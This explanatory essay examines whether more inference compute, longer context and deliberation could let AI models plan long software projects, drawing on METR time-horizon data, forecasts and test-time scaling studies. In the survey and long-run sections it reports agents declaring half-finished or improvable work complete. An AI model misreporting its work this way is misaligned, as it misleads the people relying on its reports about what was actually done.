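# Whether more inference compute and longer context could let AI models reliably plan long software projects

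## What does planning a long software project ask of an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue any text it is given. Companies now use these models to write software, and the strongest models complete, without help, tasks that would take an engineer days. Large software projects are much bigger, and dozens of people may work on one for years. Some people in the field expect models to handle projects of that size once they run faster, reason for longer and take in more text at a time. Others doubt that more computation of this kind would be enough, or that it would cost less than paying engineers. To follow the dispute, readers need some idea of what happens when a model works on a program and what researchers mean when they give the length of a task in hours.

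### How a model reads, writes and acts

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long variable name is split into several. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token and adds it to the end, and then the model runs again on the longer text. Writing a fifty-line function this way takes several hundred tokens, each depending on the ones before it. The model cannot change a token after it has been added and can only write more text after it.

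Deliberation, the reasoning text that a model writes for itself before or between its actions, helps with planning. A model that starts coding immediately has partly committed itself to a design by the end of the first line. If it first writes a few thousand tokens comparing designs, the comparison becomes part of the text it reads, and it can use that comparison when it writes the code.

The instructions, source files, deliberation, error messages and the model's own earlier output must all fit in the context window, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Text outside the window has no influence on the next token.

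A model by itself produces only text, so engineers build an agent by running the model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run the tests. The scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory files and instructions, executes the command and adds the output to the context window. The model then uses the output to write the next command. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

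Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. Every token takes some, so the amount increases when a model deliberates longer, takes more steps or makes several attempts. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and they charge several times more for tokens written than for tokens read. Even so, reading can make up most of an agent's bill, because the model rereads the whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call reads about 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together read about 10 million. Providers commonly store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge less for reusing it, which lowers the bill a good deal. The total still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, unless the scaffold shortens the history.

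### Planning, in one small request

A developer might, for example, be asked to let users of a to-do application set weekly reminders. This requires a database table that holds the reminders, a form for creating them, a background job that finds the reminders that are due and sends the emails, and a page for editing. The table has to come first because the other parts all read from it or write to it.

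The table should store each reminder's local hour together with the user's time zone. The more obvious choice is to store a moment in universal time, the clock that most servers run on, and have the job add seven days after each email. Every part written afterwards then relies on that format. The mistake shows up when someone runs a test that moves the date past the last Sunday of October, when European clocks go back, and a reminder set for nine arrives at eight. Adding an hour inside the job makes the test pass, but the editing page then shows the wrong time and the reminders go wrong again in March. Fixing the problem properly means changing the table, converting the reminders already in it, and reworking the form, the job and the page.

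Current models routinely handle requests of this size. A long project requires the same kind of work, but a test may fail several thousand steps after the choice that caused it, and forty parts may rely on that choice instead of three. The model then has to trace the failure back to that choice, even though the reasons for it may no longer be in its context window, and decide whether to patch or rebuild.

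*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from the goal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attributed six to poor planning or choice of tools, seven to faulty reasoning, and sixteen to giving up too early. The sample is small and the model long superseded, so the proportions may well have changed. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about treating every failure on a long task as a failure to plan.

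### Steps, context and memory

Chen, Wang and Qu rightly insist on distinguishing the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can process at once, and what the system retains from one session to the next. People who discuss long projects often confuse these, but each can change without the others. The number of steps is a property of the task, the context window is a property of the model, and memory is a property of the whole system, including the scaffold.

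An agent with a short context window can get through thousands of steps if its scaffold uses compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary. The summary may leave out something that matters later, such as why the reminders use universal time. Conversely, a model whose window holds an entire program may start each session with no record of what it tried in the last one, unless the scaffold saved notes to a file. A chat assistant that stores a user's preferred language has a kind of memory, even if it never faces a long task.

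A larger context window alone does not reduce the number of steps in a project or carry anything over to the next session. The scaffold, the software around the model, handles much of this. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, but they consider it an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

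Counting steps has its own weakness, since the steps may be unrelated. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. That is close to what planning a software project involves.

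### The time horizon

METR measures the length of such tasks by how long they take a human expert. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%.

To estimate it, they assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience did timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the length of each of those tasks was defined as the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored as a success or a failure.

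Success falls as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to the fall. With *t* for the human time and *p* for the model's chance of success, the curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit supplies two numbers for each model. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon: when *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The second, *β*, sets how steeply success drops as tasks grow. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate, as METR (2026) set out in a note on its statistical assumptions:

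$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs, although people very often read them that way. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The calculation leaves out the agent's running time, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so an agent that runs for a week has not shown a one-week horizon.

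METR's human times also come from people who were new to each task, not from engineers who knew the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real repairs from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held more widely, an eight-hour task on METR's scale could take a maintainer less than two hours.

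The estimates are also rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR's figure was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, asks readers to take that interval seriously. One reason for the uncertainty is that the human times are imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 29% of the tasks in the 228-task version of the suite had no usable human time, so an expert's figure was used instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the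 trend deserves more trust than the figure for any one model.

Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take a human goes from about 2 to 30 minutes. Difficulty for a model rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

The main limitation of METR's task suite as a measure of planning for large projects is the kind of task it contains. METR wrote tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scorable, and as of March 2026 none was longer than 30 hours. An engineer on a long project spends much of the time on vaguer problems, such as working out what the customer meant or which of two workable designs will hold up better over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated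 METR's measurements and added longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models now manage tasks of about a working week. They do less well on work that calls for judgment. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's own use, and METR's staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

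### How reliable is "reliably"?

A 50% success rate is convenient for statistics, but few people would call an engineer who failed half the time reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, its *β* is about 0.86, and the same curve puts its 99% horizon at roughly three minutes.

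The three-minute estimate is unreliable because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end shift the estimates at the other. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, which is reasonable but still a guess at 99%.

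How reliable an agent needs to be depends largely on what happens after it fails. If good tests catch the fault at once, an agent that succeeds half the time may be useful, since it can try again. But retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Retrying could help with the mixed third but would do little for the tasks it always failed. Where a fault can stay hidden, as the one in the reminder table would have done until October, the agent must be much more reliable. For some work that is critical and hard to check, METR puts the required success rate at 98% or more.

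## Why were large gains in speed, context and deliberation thought necessary?

Much of the case for more speed, context and deliberation dates from 2023 to 2025, when models were far weaker than today's. Models have since gained some of what its proponents found missing, though not always in the form they expected.

### A model always on its first day

Steve Newman, who co-created Writely, the startup that became Google Docs, made an early version of the case in *I'm a Senior Software Engineer*, a 2023 essay on his blog Second Thoughts. He asked what an AI would need to do his job. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest public model, had a context window of about 25,000 words. A typical person can read that in under two hours, but Newman generously counted it as a full day's reading. He therefore compared the model to an employee "perpetually in their first day on the job", who has plenty of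 general knowledge but doesn't know how the company's code is organised or what its customers have asked for.

Looking things up would solve only part of this problem. An engineer who reads a proposed change often remembers, without searching, that another part of the program relies on the code being changed. Newman wanted an AI to have that kind of recall and a record of its own decisions and the reasons for them, so it could learn from the ones that turned out badly.

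Newman's other main complaint was that GPT-4 could not explore a hard problem. He tested it on one he had solved in 2005, that of finding the part of a document that a user had just edited. Web browsers then ran programs too slowly to compare two versions character by character, so his program worked inwards from both ends, comparing whole blocks of text. It adjusted the block size by binary search, which closes in on the exact spot in few steps.

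In one chat, with hints, GPT-4 found all three ideas at different points but never combined them in one program. In the other, with almost no hints, it sometimes compared blocks but never found the other two ideas. Every program it wrote was wrong, too slow or both. It also dropped good ideas after finding them, and Newman saw no sign of a plan. Two chats with one model are weak evidence, but longer deliberation might help with this kind of failure, since GPT-4 mostly began its answer without working anything out first.

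Another of his stories is less encouraging about what more computation can do. A new search system for Google's documents needed about six times the computing power its engineers had projected, and they spent months finding out why. Testing a guess often meant adding code to record more data, then waiting a week or two for that code to reach the servers. The cause was a few hundred files, out of hundreds of millions, that thousands of people shared and kept editing. A faster model would have waited just as long for each result, so it could have saved time only by making better guesses.

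Newman expected that AI models would need several fundamental advances to plan long software projects reliably, each comparable to the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models. He doubted that it would be enough to enlarge the context window, attach a data store to a model or prompt it to write itself a plan.

Context windows have grown. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page for a model released in September, lists a window of 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words. That is thirty times what GPT-4 could take, or thirty days' reading by Newman's estimate. Memory has also improved, partly through the sort of attachment Newman doubted. Anthropic reports that the slightly older Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks and improves its results by using its own notes. Anthropic is describing its own product, and a model may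 work badly over text that fits in its window, but "first day on the job" no longer describes such a system very well.

### Months of thought, counted in tokens

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used nearly the same image a year later. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and is of little use yet, but will be quite useful in a month. He thought a very long context might give a model the equivalent of that month's experience. He also thought fairly small improvements might be enough, whereas Newman expected fundamental advances.

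His main argument was that models needed to deliberate for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. He then asked what a model could do with millions of tokens, and converted tokens into working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens of reasoning | Human working time |
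|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week |
| Millions | Several months |

The arithmetic works if the actual number of tokens in each row is two or three times the round number given. At 100 tokens a minute, half an hour comes to 3,000 tokens, half a day to 24,000 and a week to 240,000. One million tokens would last about four weeks, so "several months" requires several million.

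Aschenbrenner argued that a person can do vastly more in a few months than in a few minutes without getting any smarter, and that the same might be true of a model. The argument is weakest where it converts human working time into tokens. Someone who spends three months on a project also reads the code, runs things that fail, asks colleagues what they meant, and learns from all of it. A model that writes three million tokens may do the same, or it may repeat itself without making progress.

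He wrote that longer windows had mostly helped models to read more, and that when models wrote at length they still went astray or got stuck after a while. This didn't surprise him, because the internet contains very few records of everything a person thought during a month's work, so models had little to learn from. He proposed more training, perhaps a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. He thought this would teach models to check their work, make plans and search among solutions. He was therefore claiming that extra tokens would help after such training, which is a weaker claim than that they would help by themselves.

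To suggest how large the gain might be, he cited a 2021 result by Jones on the board game Hex, in which about sixteen times more computation during play made up for about ten times less computation in training. If language models followed the same rule, ten thousand times more deliberation would match the effect of roughly a thousand times more training compute, which he put at very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That assumption is very uncertain, because Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, while people on a software project often disagree about what the finished program should do.

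The premise that models could not use long deliberation was out of date within months. OpenAI released o1 and then o3, which reason at length before they answer. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay written soon afterwards, described a new pattern in which more inference compute reliably improved results. On a mathematics competition, o1's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute by the same factor. By late 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* described the company's most capable generally available model as working on ambiguous problems for days. METR's measurements only reach tasks of about a working week, so they cannot confirm the table's last row, where several million tokens do the work of several months.

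### How much text is a year of work?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how many tokens it would take to represent a person's experience of a job. If a model could keep all of that experience in its context window, it might continue learning after its training ended.

The estimate starts with someone who reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers. It assumes that people think as fast as they talk, 125 words a minute, and do so for six hours a day. That makes 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Reading and thinking together come to 90,000 tokens, which Epoch rounds up to 100,000:

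$$100{,}000 \times 30 \times 12 = 36 \text{ million tokens a year}$$

Epoch gives the result as about 35 million, counting 360 days in a year. With 250 working days, it would be 25 million. But an engineer working with source files and error logs may well read more than three papers' worth a day, so 35 million is a reasonable rough guide.

Recording the screen takes far more tokens. Epoch assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a window of 1 million tokens fills in a little over half an hour, 10 million in under six hours, and 10 billion in about eight months of continuous recording. Eight months of 40-hour weeks would need about 2.4 billion tokens, and a full working year about 3.6 billion, still a hundred times more than the estimate for text and speech.

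The smaller figure is probably more relevant to programming, because most of what an engineer works with is already text. Epoch discusses the objection that much of what people learn at work is tacit and is lost when they write it down. It replies that a large enough context window would reduce the need to summarise, and that a model could use its idle time to review recent work and connect what it had learned.

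Even the smaller figure is far beyond current windows. At Epoch's daily rate, a window of 1 million tokens holds ten days of work. Epoch found that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year and thought that even a fraction of that pace would bring very long contexts soon. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window of at least 1 million tokens when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.1's is no larger. Cost is one obstacle. According to Epoch, it was why Google DeepMind did not release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens. For now, an agent that works for months has to rely on notes and summaries to recall most of what it has done.

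### Why a coder also had to be fast and cheap

A good model in early 2025 typically wrote 60 tokens a second. At that speed, three million tokens, which Aschenbrenner counted as three months of thought, take about fourteen hours to write. That is quick for that much thought, but slow for anyone who has to see the result before deciding what to try next.

Speed and cost became formal conditions in the work behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that when the team began writing, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought models already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. In Kokotajlo's view, the main work left was to train them for those tasks.

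In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined the milestone they were forecasting, the superhuman coder, as an AI system that can complete the coding tasks involved in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. Using 5% of its compute budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents at this speed as it has human research engineers. The tasks include programming an experiment but not deciding which experiments are worth running, and the system must cover every researcher's area of expertise. Speed is measured by how long a task takes, regardless of how quickly the model writes. A company with 200 research engineers could therefore run 6,000 agents, each completing in a day, on average, what its best engineer completes in 30 days.

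Models' speed advantage over people is much smaller for finishing tasks than for producing text. At 60 tokens a second, a model writes 36 times as fast as Aschenbrenner assumes a person thinks, but Lifland and Jurkovic calculated from METR's data that agents finished tasks only about five times as fast as people.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain that they cared about such extreme numbers because they wanted to know when AI would greatly speed up AI research. A system that matched the best engineer at the same speed and price would not speed it up much. With much faster and more plentiful coding labour, writing code would no longer hold up research. They guessed that coding would become about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and interpret the results.

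A business that wants a new payroll system needs much less, since it gains if a model works at an engineer's pace for somewhat less than an engineer's pay. Lifland and Jurkovic used a similarly mild condition for the time horizon, counting a task only if the AI did it at least as quickly and cheaply as a human. Without such a limit, a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by spending more. METR's agents were well within the cost limit, averaging perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the human cost. Jurkovic nevertheless guessed that the first systems able to do a superhuman coder's work would be 10 to 100 times too expensive to compete with an engineer's hourly pay, though he thought developers might keep running costs low from the start.

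AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since relaxed its main milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) centres on an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff using 5% of its compute and does not have to be 30 times faster or more numerous. But Kokotajlo still counted difficulty with learning on the job among the two most plausible limits of current methods, although he thought large stores of files and regular retraining might make up for it.

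### Stating the claim so that it could fail

Optimists claim that a model no more capable per token than today's best could reliably finish software projects that take a team months, for less than the team's wages, if it were faster, had a longer context and deliberated more. Testing this claim requires changing one factor at a time.

Speed is the easiest of the three to vary. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If speed is what limits projects, the same model with the same token budget should deliver accepted software nearly 2.5 times as fast in fast mode, including time spent waiting for test results and people's answers.

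A test of longer context could have the same model attempt the same long project twice on equal budgets, once with the code and the full history in its window and once with a small window and a file of notes. The model should be clearly better at tracing a late failure back to an early decision when it has the larger window.

Aschenbrenner's table provides a test of whether more deliberation is enough. If the table is right, a model given ten times as many tokens should succeed just as often on projects about ten times as long. If its success rate falls as token budget and project length grow together, the model lacks something other than thinking time.

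To pass the cost test, a model must keep its cost ratio, the cost of its attempt divided by a human's pay for the same task, below one on these larger projects. Lifland and Jurkovic took a similar rule from a forecasting survey that limits an AI's compute to what a human's wages for equally good work would buy. For a real project, the cost should also include failed attempts and the time engineers spend checking the result.

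## Does letting a model reason for longer produce better plans?

Researchers have tested Aschenbrenner's claim about deliberation more than any other part of the case, though mostly on tasks that take a model minutes or hours. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a project of several months, but they show fairly clearly what extra inference compute improves and under what conditions.

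### Thinking longer, trying again and revising

The simplest way to use more inference compute on a problem is to let the model reason for longer, which gives it more chances to catch an early mistake.

A developer can also run the same model several times from the beginning and keep one of the results. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

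$$1-(1-p)^k$$

since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that they all fail. With a 20% chance per attempt, ten attempts contain at least one success 89% of the time. But someone still has to find it. A developer who picks one of the ten at random gets a correct one 20% of the time, exactly as if the model had tried once.

Tests can do the finding if they are good enough. Suppose they pass every correct program and also a quarter of the wrong ones. Of ten attempts, about two will be right and pass, and about two will be wrong and pass, so a developer who takes any program that passes will be right about half the time. A hundred attempts would do no better, because they add right and wrong programs to the pile in the same proportion. In general, if the tests let through a fraction *f* of wrong attempts, success cannot rise above

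$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If only 1% of attempts at a task are right and tests catch 95% of the wrong ones, choosing an attempt that passes will give a right one at most about 17% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. Developers would most like to use repeated attempts on hard tasks like this, which also need the most accurate checking.

Finally, the model can revise its work in response to a failed test or its own criticism. An agent does this throughout a long run. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a choice between a longer run, which gives an agent room for extended loops of work, and parallel runs, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

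### Picking the right fix out of ten

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code, and the edit counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the benefit of repeated attempts remains when a system has to choose one of them. A cheap model first read every Python file in the project, about 2.9 million tokens per issue, and flagged the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, then wrote a script to reproduce the bug and an edit to fix it. It had up to eight rounds for each and received the results of running its code along the way. The system produced ten script-and-edit pairs for every issue.

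At least one of the ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the issues. Choosing among them at random would have resolved 45.8%. Running all ten of the model's scripts on every edit, and keeping the edit that passed most often, resolved 53.0%. The best method had the model write new tests to tell apart the three edits with the most passes, and it resolved 57.4%. That is about half of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. On another 12.4% of issues, around 60 bugs, the system had generated a correct edit but submitted a wrong one. The whole experiment cost about $2,300, or less than $5 an issue.

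After the first few rounds, the share of issues with a correct edit was about the same whether the money went on more rounds or more attempts. The exception was when the model had wrongly approved its own edit. Further rounds then achieved nothing, while a new attempt at least started afresh.

Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet still have difficulty choosing among their own answers. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive reasoning models each attempt 100 competition programming problems. When a model answered once, it was right in 419 of the 500 cases. When it wrote three programs and then chose one itself, it was right in only 376. Most of the loss occurred because the model often failed to name a usable choice, so the system submitted nothing. Keeping the first available program in those cases would have raised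 the number to 437. Running the three programs on the examples printed with each problem, and keeping the one that passed most, would have given 453 at lower cost. The models' own judgment was of some use in choosing a program, but less than running the code.

A plan can't be tested by running it, as code can. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 review, distinguishes tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a machine can check the answer, from open-ended ones, where evaluators rely on rubrics, preferences or another model's verdict. Designing a large program is mostly open-ended, because no test suite can check the design when the model writes it.

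### Trying again with the error message

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, revises failed fixes on the same 500 issues. Whenever a fix failed, the system restored the project to its original state, showed the model the failed fix and the test output, and let it start again. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model on such second attempts.

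| Attempts allowed | Issues resolved | Formula's result if every issue had a 41.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 66.0% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 67.9% | 98.7% |
| 11 | 70.7% | 99.7% |

The second attempt added 11 percentage points and the eleventh added 0.4, while the tokens used per issue rose from 1.9 million to 10.2 million. The formula in the last column is inaccurate because issues are not equally hard. The model makes later attempts only on issues it has already failed to solve, and its chance of solving many of those is close to zero. Similarly, METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

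A second attempt can succeed by luck, even without error messages to learn from. Liufu and colleagues therefore compared second attempts that had this feedback with fresh ones that did not. Before the special training, the model did slightly worse with feedback, repairing 11.6% of its failures compared with 13.7% without it. After the training, it repaired 19.0% with feedback and 17.0% without. The trained model repaired only 15.7% when it saw its failed fix but no test output, perhaps because models tend to stick to a first idea they can see. These results fit Aschenbrenner's view that extra tokens help once training has taught a model to use them.

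The feedback in this experiment was unusually good because it came from the same tests that decided whether the issue counted as resolved. A developer with an unsolved bug rarely has such tests. In one issue, a file-processing routine in Django, a tool for building websites, crashed when its maximum number of passes was zero, because the code set a flag only inside the loop. A version of the model with more conventional training moved that line to before the loop, which fixed the crash but broke 30 existing tests. The specially trained version added a line before the loop, left the original in place, and broke none. Testing only the reported crash would not have revealed the difference between the two fixes.

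When a model has only its own criticism to go on, revision can do harm. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

where *p* is the share of answers that were right to begin with, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones gains only if it started below 80% accuracy. Better models have less to gain and more to spoil.

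In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, completed 48.7% of everyday tasks across several apps when it worked without interruption, and 34.4% when it had to stop and review its progress every two steps.

### Comparing plans before acting

A model could also draft several plans, compare them and carry out only the best. Yang and colleagues tried this on the same 160 chores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed four more chores when it chose between two plans than it did without the comparison, and three more when it chose among four. Gains this small could easily be chance. Two of the other models failed to complete the procedure on most chores, so their results are weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, completed 92.5% of the chores in a single run without comparing plans.

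Simulating the plans seems to work better. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 simulated each candidate plan using predicted responses, and the system then carried out the plan with the best predicted outcome. On AppWorld, the benchmark from which Yang and colleagues took their chores, success rose from 52.3% with one candidate to 59.5% with four and 65.3% with sixteen. On τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests, it rose from 52.4% to 78.7% with sixteen candidates, and half of that gain came from adding the second candidate.

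The two studies used different models, so their results are only loosely comparable. The difference may arise because a simulation can reveal the step at which a plan would fail, whereas a model that reads four drafts can judge them only by impression. Predicting an app's reply to a request is fairly easy, but to compare two designs for a large program this way, a model would have to predict how each will hold up after a year of changes that nobody has asked for yet.

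### Where long runs flatten out

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that work for hours, on longer jobs than fixing one bug, using records from two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and its records included 665 usable runs by seven models. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours, and its public records cover 1,517 runs by nine models. Both benchmarks let an agent submit work repeatedly and count its best score out of 100.

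To learn what a stall means, the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment, so that neither task difficulty nor model ability could explain the differences. When a run had gone twice as long without improving, its odds of improving in the next step were about 8% lower on AutoLab, a barely detectable effect, and 26% lower on FrontierSWE. Headroom, the gap between a run's best score and the level that other runs reached on the task, predicted the size of the next improvement, but a stall did not. When a run had 10 points of headroom, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

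The agents paid little attention to either. On AutoLab, agents chose to stop in 66% of runs, typically after about a third of the allotted time, and in nearly nine in ten of those runs they declared the work complete. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, even if it had not raised their score. Comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline. Kwa and colleagues had seen similar behavior in o1, which gave up too early in half of the failed runs they examined.

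When a graph of score against time levels off, some of the levelling comes from agents that stopped early. Zheng and colleagues put that share at 28% on AutoLab. The rest came from slower progress in runs that were still going. Progress also slows on EdgeBench, a similar benchmark whose scaffold doesn't let agents stop. Of the gains each model made between hours two and twelve, 31% to 43% came after hour six. The figure would be 39% if gains followed the logarithm of time, which is roughly the pattern o1 showed in mathematics.

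Starting a new run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, easily recovered some of the unused time and added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Restarting stalled runs did no better than simpler ways of dividing the time, because a restart discards the work done so far. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they assume that a restarted agent would have behaved as agents did in the other recorded runs.

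A developer with a large budget has to decide when to end one long session and start another. If one person makes twice as many independent attempts as another with the same model, the first person will have the best result two times in three. Doubling the length of a session is therefore worthwhile only if the longer session beats the shorter one more often than that. Otherwise, the developer would do at least as well to start over and keep the better result. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that long sessions eventually reach this point, with each further stretch of work gaining less than independent attempts would.

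On AutoLab, however, continuing a run beat starting a fresh one even after 30% of the budget had passed without improvement. The two findings are compatible if the turning point comes later than most of these runs lasted. How much extra compute helps probably also depends on how the developer spends it. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that giving an agent more compute at every step of a long task soon stops helping. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got more out of a fixed budget by running many small teams side by side.

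All of these agents received a score each time they submitted work. Most software projects have no such score, and nobody knows how well a second team would have done, so it is hard to estimate how much room for improvement there is.

### Planning puzzles

Computer scientists have studied a stricter form of planning since long before language models existed. A formal planning task lists the objects, the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. For example, a truck in Paris might have to deliver a package to London, driving only between connected cities. The planner has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a program can immediately check whether it works.

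Early language models were bad at planning. PlanBench, a 2023 test suite, includes block-stacking tasks with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Models could not reliably solve even these, and they did worse when researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with random strings. Several studies concluded that language models cannot plan.

That conclusion is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. They compared language models without tools against specialised planning programs that had half an hour per task.

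| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

PlanBench is now close to solved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's small Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench task sets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but solved every task in three of the four sets when used within a system built around a formal planning language.

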